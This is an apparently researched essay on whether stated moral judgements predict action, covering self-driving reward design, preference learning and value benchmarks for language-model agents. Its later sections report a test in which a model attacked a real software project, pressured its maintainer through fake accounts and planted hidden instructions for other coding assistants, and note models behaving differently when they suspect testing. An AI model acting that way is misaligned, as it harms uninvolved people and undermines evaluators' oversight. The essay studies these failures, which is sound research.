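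That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the laboratory result of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. So the experiment doesn't show that the ratings predicted actions worse than they predicted answers to another written question. Only about 30 students refused to press the button, which left little variation to predict. The ratings also measured what students considered appropriate rather than what they expected to do. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

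The students weren't sure the shocks were real. On average, they thought it 55% likely that the mice would get no shocks. So to them, the "real" dilemma was a choice between two gambles, while the written version described a certain shock.

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) replaced the lives in trolley problems with real money. In an online experiment, 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley questions four or five years earlier each made 15 choices that could destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Those who had always minimised deaths in the earlier questions were 13 percentage points more likely than the rest to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario. However, some scenarios had bonuses on only one track, which made the better choice obvious. Across only the scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable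 from chance.

Bostyn's group published a replication of the mouse study in 2025, and Dickinson describes the results of this line of work as mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, draws a similar conclusion about the wider evidence and suggests one likely reason. Many studies measured both the answer and the behaviour only once, and a single observation contains so much random error that even a strong link between people's values and their actions could look weak. Similarly, watching a driver pass a cyclist a few times wouldn't reveal the car's 1.4-centimetre shift.

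### Which answer should a car follow?

A defender of surveys might say that a car shouldn't copy what people do under pressure. Krügel and Uhl argue that people's judgements may carry moral weight precisely because they make them beforehand, with no personal stake in the outcome. On this view, a self-driving car can commit its passengers to principles that human drivers let their own interests override, so a gap between what people say and what they do is no reason to ignore what they say.

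This is a reasonable argument for consulting the public, but it doesn't determine which question to ask. People gave both of these answers in advance: they approved of a car that sacrifices its passengers, and they wanted to ride in one that protects them. The experiments with headsets and mice also complicate the idea that pressure corrupts people's principles. In both, people who had to act were more willing to harm one to spare several, though they could not benefit from doing so. Perhaps seeing the victims made them take the larger harm more seriously, or they had less time to think of objections.

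People may also want to choose differently the second time they face a dilemma. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants choose between letting two people receive real, painful electric shocks and redirecting the harm to a third person. All the victims were working with the researchers. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted their decisions. The victims' sex and how close they were to the participant made no significant difference.

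Each participant made the decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Their preference depended on who had already suffered, so no fixed set of harm weights could describe it. A fleet trained only on first decisions would harm the same side every time, which most of those who switched were trying to avoid.

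## What choices between whole trajectories reveal

One-shot questions work much better when each option is a whole trajectory, because two complete drives can differ in speed, time lost, how much room each person gets and whether anybody is harmed. A questioner can also offer a gamble, such as a 99% chance of one drive and a 1% chance of another.

Like Hu and colleagues' planner, many current systems choose between whole candidate trajectories every time they plan. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a scheme in which one neural network proposes the candidates and another scores them. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) picks from 64 candidates, each giving the car's position and heading every half second for four seconds. An experimenter could give such a scoring network two trajectories and see which scores higher. The car would normally replan before finishing either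 trajectory, but this test is still far closer to how it decides than a question about an elderly man and a boy.

### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues used questions about whole drives to check the reward functions that researchers had published for training self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a drive, so they got the missing details from the researchers.

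"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Hardly anyone would choose the crash. Nine of the ten reward functions the paper examines were clear enough to calculate the total reward in both cases, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

Designers can easily write such a reward function by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than the 0 points for staying parked. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or overtaking, as well as outcomes. All eight teams that explained how they had set their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove well enough. That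 procedure can easily miss a crash penalty that is far too small, because nobody checks what choices the penalty implies.

Comparing whole drives also exposes subtler mistakes. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

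### Kilometres per collision

Two reward functions passed the parked-car test, but a function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still tolerate a very high risk of crashing. To measure that tolerance, Knox and colleagues added a drive that reaches its destination. Call the crash A, the parked car B and the successful drive C. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which an agent is equally content with B for certain and with a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

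G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A).

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(A)].

Suppose the 10-kilometre route still earns 1 point per kilometre, but a crash now loses 1,000. Parking scores 0, success scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 1,000 = −995. Driving and parking have the same average score when the chance of success, p, is 995/1,005, or about 99%. A car that maximised its average reward would therefore set off whenever its chance of crashing was below about 1%.

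A risk per trip is hard to compare with anything, so Knox and colleagues converted it into a distance. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash:

kilometres per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the route.

Here p/(1 − p) is 99.5, so the result is 100 routes, or 1,000 kilometres. That distance equals the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre. This shortcut works for any route length, as long as parking scores zero and the car earns points at a constant rate.

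For comparison, American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles (490,000 kilometres), according to national figures that Waymo cites. A reward function that gives 1 point per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 490,000 points to hold a car to that standard.

None of the nine reward functions came anywhere near this. Knox and colleagues compared them with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they got by multiplying the crash rate of that age group by 37. All nine would favour driving over parking even if the car crashed more often than the drunk teenagers. The strictest would still do so at 2,000 times their crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should hold it to real-world standards.)

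A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too high, it may learn never to move. Researchers therefore had a practical reason to keep penalties low, and the low penalties don't show that they thought crashes hardly mattered. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty to its true level as the car improves. The low penalties also don't show how the trained cars drove, because the test uses only the reward function. The calculation holds only for an agent that maximises its average reward.

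### Scores out of ten

Those nine reward functions date from 2017 to 2020. Developers now commonly test planners on a shared benchmark that scores short trajectories. *NTR* (2026) lists the terms of one such score, EPDMS, which include whether the car causes a collision, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights, makes progress, leaves enough time before a possible collision and drives smoothly.

Other tests measure how closely a planner's choice matches an expert's driving. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), scoring networks rank 133 candidate trajectories. The paper's own network chose the one closest to the expert's path only 12% of the time. Its choices were on average 1.56 metres from that path over six seconds, compared with 0.33 metres for the closest candidates and 5 metres for random ones. Many candidates are nearly the same, so the low hit rate matters less than the distance. But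 distance alone is a poor guide to values, because a 1.5-metre error towards a pedestrian gets the same score as a 1.5-metre error away from one.

Waymo has instead asked people to judge the driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or a flock of birds on the road. For some of them, trained raters find the moment when the critical event first becomes visible. Software generates up to 64 ways for the car to continue and narrows them, usually to fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which has to be good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10. Each starts at 10 and loses 2 points for a safety problem, a broken law or a late reaction, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide.

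A planner's trajectory then earns the same score as a rated one if it stays close enough to it. At speeds of 11 metres a second or more, it must be within 1 metre to either side after three seconds and within 1.8 metres after five, with more leeway along the road. Beyond those distances the score falls steeply, and at one and a half times the distance even a perfect 10 has dropped to the minimum of 4.

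Knox and colleagues' indifference test shows why that minimum matters. Suppose that overtaking a slow vehicle scores 10 if it goes well and that waiting behind it scores 9, because the rater finds the braking unnecessary. If overtaking goes badly, it scores 4. The planner is indifferent when

9 = 10p + 4(1 − p),

so p is 5/6. A planner that maximised its average score would overtake unless the chance of a bad outcome exceeded one in six. The result is the same if the bad outcome is a death, since nothing can score below 4. Even with a minimum of 0, the planner would accept a risk of one in ten.

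Xu and colleagues designed the score to compare planners across many scenes, not to measure how bad a crash is, and it seems useful for comparing planners. Among 19 entries in Waymo's public challenge, those that stayed closer to the recorded drive got only slightly better scores from the raters, so the ratings add information beyond distance from that drive. But the score can also become a training objective. Poutine, which used it as a reward in training, ranked first among the six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. The score also gives the minimum to any path far from all three rated ones, so a harmless but unusual route can score the same as a collision.

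### Learning a reward from comparisons

Engineers can also infer a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people often find it hard to demonstrate the driving they want or to give a manoeuvre a numerical score. Watching two trajectories and picking one is easier.

The usual method describes each trajectory by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars, and treats the total reward G as a weighted sum of them. It then assumes that a person chooses trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

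P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[G(A) − G(B)])).

When the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either option. When A's total is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The software fits the weights that best explain the answers.

Suppose trajectory A passes a cyclist with half a metre more room than B but takes 2 seconds longer. Someone who picks A values the extra room at more than 2 seconds. If the same person picks B when A takes 4 seconds longer, the value is between 2 and 4 seconds, and the next question might use a 3-second difference. Sadigh and colleagues automated this for many reward weights at once. Their system generates the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, it found the right reward function faster than a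 system that didn't choose its questions this way. When real people used it, their answers led to broadly similar reward functions. Choosing each question takes computing time, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes generating several at once.

The choice of questions limits what the answers can reveal. In a driving experiment in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the reward function had seven features:

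- distance from the centre of the lane
- distance from the edge of the road
- alignment with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- driving backwards

After discarding any reward function that encouraged the car to crash, the researchers combined 19 plausible ones with 40 traffic situations to make 7,000 questions, each a choice between two trajectories. Each trajectory was the best possible one under some reward function, so people were in effect choosing between two reward functions.

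That sensibly avoided wasting people's time, but it means that the experiment couldn't measure how bad people think a crash is. It also couldn't measure how they weigh a pedestrian's safety, because none of the features involves pedestrians. A driving simulation in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) drew on 10,000 randomly generated questions, but none of its five features involves pedestrians either. Knox and colleagues note that a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. They add that nobody can fully check a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, and recommend testing it with cases like the one with the parked car.

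### Reward or regret

The formula for P(A over B) assumes that people add up the reward within each clip they watch. Since 2022, several papers have argued that people don't do this.

Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second it is on the road and many more for a collision. Two three-second clips show it approaching a parked van. In one it slows from 50 to 30 km/h, and in the other it stays at 50. Nobody steps out in either clip, so both total −3, and a formula based on these totals predicts that viewers will be equally likely to prefer either clip. But many viewers would prefer the car to slow down, because they know someone might still step out. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same point with two clips that both total −2.

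The alternative theory is that people judge by regret, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best the car could have done. Leaving out chance and discounting, the regret of a clip that starts in state s₁ and ends in state s_T is

V*(s₁) − [G + V*(s_T)],

where V* is the value of a state if the car drives as well as possible from then on. The bracket adds what the car has earned to what it can still earn. The fast clip ends in a more dangerous state, so V*(s_T) is lower and the regret is higher, assuming that the danger outweighs the time saved.

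*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than accumulated reward did, and that assuming regret led to better learned reward functions. Many researchers still use accumulated reward, partly because so much work already builds on it and partly because it is simpler, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). To calculate regret, the software must recompute the best possible driving each time it revises its reward estimate. The 2025 paper also tries the reverse approach of influencing people so that their answers fit the model.

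The wrong assumption can distort what the software learns about people's values. If viewers prefer the slow clip because of the danger ahead, software that assumes they are judging accumulated reward will learn to reward driving slowly past vans for its own sake. This may do no harm on similar streets, where the car should slow down anyway, but on a motorway with no pedestrians it might slow down for every parked van.

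Comparing whole drives avoids much of this problem. No reward remains after a drive ends, so V*(s_T) is zero. Two complete drives from the same starting point have the same V*(s₁), so the one with more accumulated reward always has less regret. The two theories therefore give the same answer for Knox and colleagues' crash and parked car, but different answers for the three seconds beside a van.

### Different rewards, same driving

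It might seem better to watch the car and skip the questions. But quite different reward functions can produce exactly the same driving.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one way this happens in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this change, known as potential shaping, never alters which policies are best. Suppose Φ is −5 whenever the car is beside a parked van and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting (γ = 1), the car loses 5 points each time it draws level with a van and regains them once it has passed. These cancel out over a whole drive, so the car drives as before. Somebody who read R′ might think its designer disliked vans, but this ambiguity is fairly harmless for anyone interested in values, because the trade-offs between complete drives stay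 the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function can't be detected from each kind of data, even with unlimited data. Watching an agent that always acts optimally is one of the least informative methods. The agent's reward in states it never visits could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make those states worth entering.

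This applies directly to the man and the boy. Suppose a car can keep its speed past a van, which gains 5 points, but has a one in 10,000 chance of ending up where it can't stop and must hit one of them. Slowing down removes that chance. Consider three controllers:

| Controller | Hitting the man | Hitting the boy | Expected result of keeping speed | What it does at the van | Whom it would hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
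| Impartial | −100,000 | −100,000 | 5 − 10 = −5 | slows down | either |
| Spares the boy | −100,000 | −10,000,000 | 5 − 10 = −5 | slows down | the man |
| Spares the man | −10,000,000 | −100,000 | 5 − 10 = −5 | slows down | the boy |

All three slow down every time, so no amount of watching could tell them apart. A single dilemma, however, would distinguish the second from the third. The best argument for keeping such questions is that the better a car is at avoiding dilemmas, the less we can learn from its driving about what it would do in one.

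Driving in one set of conditions can also be a poor guide to driving in another. Suppose hard braking on a dry road stops the car cleanly 90% of the time and causes a skid 10% of the time. One reward function gives 0 for a clean stop and −10 for a skid, and another gives −1 for both. Braking averages −1 under both functions, so a car with either one brakes equally readily. On an icy road where half of all hard stops end in a skid, the averages are −5 and −1, and the car with the first function will avoid hard braking much more. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment can be wrong in almost any way wherever actions have different consequences. Watching the car in several environments would help distinguish the two functions, as would having it compare a skid with a clean stop.

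The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that fits the theory perfectly. Real data would leave more uncertainty, because the number of drives is limited and planners make mistakes.

### Waiting for rare harms

The most direct way to learn what a car's driving does to people is to count the injured and the dead, but this takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than F, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes

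n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F),

or 275 million miles without a single death. More precise conclusions take much longer:

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

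A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and more than 500 years to drive 11 billion.

Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars, and Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles nearly reach the first target for deaths. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures, about three people would have died over that distance. Large improvements also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. Waymo argues on these grounds that it has driven far enough to compare serious-injury crashes, which it puts at 95% below the human rate. Crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare even sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock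 start from total ignorance, whereas developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so its miles only have to add to the confidence they already have.

These replies concern whether a car is safe. Finding out how a car divides harm between people takes far more driving. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Waymo has had seven pedestrian injury crashes so far, and at the same rate it would need about 3.7 billion miles to reach 96. The company will presumably have replaced its software many times by then. Kalra and Paddock also observe that safety becomes harder to measure as cars improve.

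### What each kind of evidence can identify

| Evidence | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One dilemma with certain outcomes | which outcome is worse | how much worse |
| Many comparisons of complete drives | the order of all the drives | the size of the gaps, if the answers contain no errors |
| Choices between gambles over drives | the relative size of the gaps | the probabilities the car would estimate on the road |
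| Ordinary driving | trade-offs in situations the car meets, combined with its estimates of risk | what it would do in situations it avoids |
| Crash records | how often each kind of harm happens | whether values, sensors or luck explain it |

Comparisons can reveal more when people make mistakes. If someone always picks the better drive, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one. If they pick it 73% of the time in one case and 95% in another, the formula for P(A over B) shows how strong each preference is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this works only if the mistakes follow exactly the pattern the formula assumes. Choices between gambles don't require that assumption, but they do require one about the risk metric. If an agent maximises its average reward, its choices between gambles over complete drives determine everything about the reward function except its overall scale, potential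 shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards for events that can't happen.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities whenever each can reveal something that the other can't. In the parked van example, passing at 40 km/h showed only that W, the delay the car treats as equal to one death, was between 18/q and 167/q seconds, where q is the car's estimate of the chance that somebody steps out. Suppose the car's planner is also asked about gambles, and is indifferent between a certain delay of 50 seconds and a one in a million chance of a death. Then W is 50 million seconds and, if the same W produces the car's driving, q must lie between about one in 2.8 million and one in 300,000. If people actually step out from behind vans once in 30,000 passes, the car is underestimating the danger at least tenfold, and its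 developers should correct that estimate before they change the weight on a pedestrian's life.

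## Whether language-model agents act as they answer

The estimate of q at the parked van assumes that a single W produces both the planner's answers about gambles and the car's driving. Engineers can ensure this by giving the planner one cost function for both. Nobody writes such a function for a language model, but researchers can give the same model a dilemma in one session and a long task in another, then check whether its actions match its answers.

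van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use what they observe to adapt how they act. A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that prompts the model, passes its commands to other programs and returns the results.

A language-model agent is only partly comparable to a car. It takes discrete steps, such as running a search or editing a file, that can't be made arbitrarily small. One command can delete a database, so single steps probably matter more often than single steering commands. The agent can also usually stop without hurting anybody, unlike a car at speed. But like a controller, it makes many small decisions that change what it faces next, and it sees only part of its situation. Its most important choices may also come well before anything looks like a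 moral decision.

### What a dilemma benchmark measures

Researchers have often used dilemmas as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that such benchmarks don't measure what their users suppose. If the items are the Moral Machine's crash scenes, the score shows how closely a model's choices match those of the average player, not whether the choices are right.

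A dilemma has no right answer by design, so a better survey wouldn't solve this problem. Like Lawlor, LaCroix thinks philosophers use dilemmas to explain people's intuitions, reaching conclusions of the form "if your intuitions are roughly these, this principle explains them". LaCroix therefore considers it a category mistake to treat one answer as a pass and another as a fail.

Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could object that agreement with the public is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this but thinks it misses the point, since researchers often present such agreement as a measure of ethics. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that makes people ask whose values they are.

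A defender of benchmarks can stop claiming that they identify right answers and still use them to compare models. For example, Takemoto's finding that larger models come closer to human averages holds whether or not those averages are morally sound. LaCroix's argument doesn't apply to this use. However, LaCroix and Luccioni describe a benchmark as a sample that should be representative as well as fixed. Asking every model the same questions makes the comparison fair, but it helps predict conduct only if models that answer differently also act differently.

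### The same conflicts as questions and as tasks

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Agent-ValueBench*. They built 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task brings two values into conflict without naming them. For example, an agent might have to clear a backlog of benefit claims by the evening when one claimant's file lacks a form. An agent that leans towards care might look for the missing details elsewhere, while one that leans towards authority might reject the file as the rules require.

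For each task, the researchers prepared two reference trajectories, one for each value, and a list of behaviours that would distinguish them. A judge model read everything the agent did and gave each behaviour 0, 1 or 2 points. These points became a score from 0 to 10 for each value, and the comparisons across tasks produced a ranking. The study covered 14 models, four harnesses and more than 60,000 runs.

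For four of the models, the researchers also turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions. They compared the rankings for two sets of values: five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and six traits connected with wanting firm answers, such as a preference for order and discomfort with ambiguity. In the correlations below, which are calculated from the published rankings, 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

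| Model | Top moral value in answers | Top moral value in tasks | Correlation, moral values | Correlation, firm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | care | loyalty | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | authority | care | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | care | fairness | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | loyalty | fairness | −0.10 | 0.37 |

The average correlation between a model's answers and its own conduct is 0.20. DeepSeek's model put authority first when it answered questions and last when it worked on tasks. The average correlation between a model's answers and the other models' conduct is 0.16, so in this small sample a model's answers predicted its own conduct barely better than they predicted another model's. The lists are very short, though, and eight such correlations are compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

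Apart from whether the model acts, the two versions also differ in that the multiple-choice question lists the competing behaviours, while the agent has to think of them itself. Seeing the list might be enough to change what a model chooses.

Dong and colleagues support their result with a theorem that questions and tasks give a model the same value profile if and only if they produce the same distribution of evidence about its values. The theorem is nearly true by definition, because the profile contains the average of every bounded score that anyone could assign to the evidence. One such score is 1 if a particular event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and its average is the probability of that event, so identical profiles must give every event the same probability. The theorem would apply equally to a questionnaire in English and its French translation. Only the experiment can show whether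 a model's values differ between questions and tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that they must.

The scoring seems fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 runs, the judge model's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of human psychologists, and the model and the psychologists agreed in 92% of cases on which value the agent had favoured, if either. The design also avoids one weakness of the trolley problem, because the tasks had to be written so that no early choice settles all the later ones.

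But the tasks are still constructed conflicts. Like MoralityGym, the benchmark shows which value an agent favors when two conflict, but not how often the agent's own earlier choices cause such conflicts. And like a single dilemma, it ranks values without showing how much of one an agent would give up for another.

### Advice is still text

Two other 2026 studies compare the values that models state with the values in their advice. Both are often relevant to discussions of "action", but the models in them only produce text.

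Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, such as security, benevolence and power. They then took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible responses, each expressing one of the ten values. They turned these into 15,000 questions with four options each. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and how often they chose responses expressing each value was 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same exercise with fewer questions.

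These correlations are calculated over only ten values. If we treat the ten as a random sample, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. Testing ten models adds little information, because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The study therefore can't show whether models that place a higher stated value on benevolence also give more benevolent advice.

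The models may have agreed with each other for another reason. People's average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the models. Perhaps both people and models avoided the responses written to express power or hedonism because those responses were often just bad advice, which even someone who values pleasure might not recommend.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used more specific questions. For each of 4,941 situations, they asked a model whether its advice should encourage each of ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. The model then wrote the advice, either directly or after setting out its reasoning in four steps, and a judge model labelled the values in the result. The researchers measured agreement with a score that averages the accuracy for the three labels and reaches 1 if everything matches. These are the results for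 the 500 situations that all four models faced:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The stated values predict the advice better than chance, though far from perfectly. Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. The gap between stated values and advice is probably smaller than the scores suggest, because the researchers counted a value as neutral if the advice didn't mention it. A model may favour tradition and still leave it out of a short reply about a job offer. The judge also makes mistakes, and it agreed with human labels less than two people agreed with each other. Random errors would lower the score even for a perfectly consistent model.

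### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went beyond the exercise and attacked a real software project. It submitted a malicious change to the code and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

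Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the situation to find out why. When the record of a task grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.

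The researchers ran two tests starting from each edited summary. In one, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses to its commands. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

The test is similar to looking for an indifference point. Mythos 5's answers switched after about four additions, when it began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Its conduct hadn't switched even with all 16, and it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

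Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

This is much stronger evidence than the studies of advice, because the question and the task concern the same act in the same situation, and the task requires the model to carry it out. But as in a dilemma test, the other models were given a situation they hadn't brought about, because the summary came from Mythos 5's run and put them in the middle of an attack. Their conduct shows whether they would continue the attack, but not whether they would have reached that point on their own. The institute also gave eight models 100 similar simulated assignments, and reports that models other than Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in those too.

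### Possible reasons for the gap

The wording of the question explains some of the gap. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear difference between answers and conduct. The other three attackers presumably said "harmful" more readily than "real". Wording also mattered in Huang and colleagues' experiment on advice, where rephrasing the instructions changed the questionnaire scores by about 9% on average, but the choices of advice by only 2.5%. A questionnaire may therefore be a worse instrument than a concrete case, even before anyone compares either with conduct.

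Lost context can't easily explain what Mythos 5 did. On a long task, an agent may forget a warning it read hours earlier, whereas a separate question can give it all the facts. But Järviniemi and colleagues used the same edited summary for both tests, so the model had the same information when it answered and when it acted.

The model may have paid less attention to that information during the task. A direct question makes it consider the maintainer, while the task makes it consider how to get the code accepted. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A dilemma test has the same effect as the direct question, because its prompt includes the possibility that somebody gets hurt.

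Harness effects are harder to rule out in general. Dong and colleagues moved three models from a basic harness to more elaborate ones, such as Codex and Claude Code. For the two sets of values in the table above, the average correlation between a model's rankings in the basic harness and in another one is about 0.5. That is higher than the 0.2 between answers and tasks, but low enough that what look like the agent's values may partly come from the harness. The effect also varies by model. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's closed-mindedness score from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67.

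The researchers argue that harnesses matter about as much as the choice of model. But their comparison is uneven because it compares changes in single values with differences between models' averages over many values. Models also differ widely on single values, with scores for authority in the basic harness ranging from 2.1 to 7.8.

A model that suspects it is being tested may attack because it believes its target is simulated and nobody will get hurt, or refrain because it thinks researchers are checking its ethics. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the second effect partly explains Opus 5.5's good record, since its reasoning mentioned ethics tests more often. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it so often recognised the simulation.

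The first effect resembles the problem of inferring W from a car's speed. Suppose a model treats an attack on a real stranger as 100 times as bad as failing its task. If it puts the chance that the stranger is real at 0.5% while it works, the expected harm is half as bad as failing, so it attacks. If a direct question leads it to put the chance at 90%, the expected harm is 90 times as bad as failing, so it calls the attack wrong. The model gives harm the same weight in both cases but makes a different estimate of whether the stranger is real.

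In a POMDP, that would be a factual error, because the agent's belief depends on what it observes and not on what it wants. Mythos 5's beliefs may work differently. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses the assistant might also have one. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. However, the maintainer was real, so bad arguments for that conclusion may have been harder to spot. The researchers describe the pattern as motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model's estimate of the risk depends partly on its goal, and an observer can't separate the estimate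 from the weight even in principle.

They also suggest that Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't test this, because testing it would require details of the training.

### When words did guide conduct

All seven models consistently said that the attack would cause harm, but only one of them never attacked. This is a problem for the claim that benchmarks compare models fairly. A question can predict differences in conduct only if models answer it differently. These models were all asked the same question and gave much the same answer, so their answers couldn't identify the one that would refrain.

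A model's conclusions during a task might be more informative. *AI Safety* (2026) describes two incidents from that year. In one, an older model recognised that its target was probably real and continued. In the other, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. Two cases are too few to show how often such a conclusion changes what a model does next.

Written values can also guide an agent if the harness supplies them while the agent works. Dong and colleagues gave each of three models a new ranking of the five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from the one it normally showed. They put the ranking in the prompt in some runs and installed it as a "skill" in others. A skill is a set of instructions and worked examples that the harness makes available during the task.

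Across the seven combinations of model and elaborate harness, the skill put an average of 2.7 of the five values in exactly the right place. The prompt averaged 1.0, the same as a random order would. The skill's results varied widely. With the skill, GPT-5.4 reproduced the entire ranking in Codex but put only care in the right place in OpenClaw, another harness.
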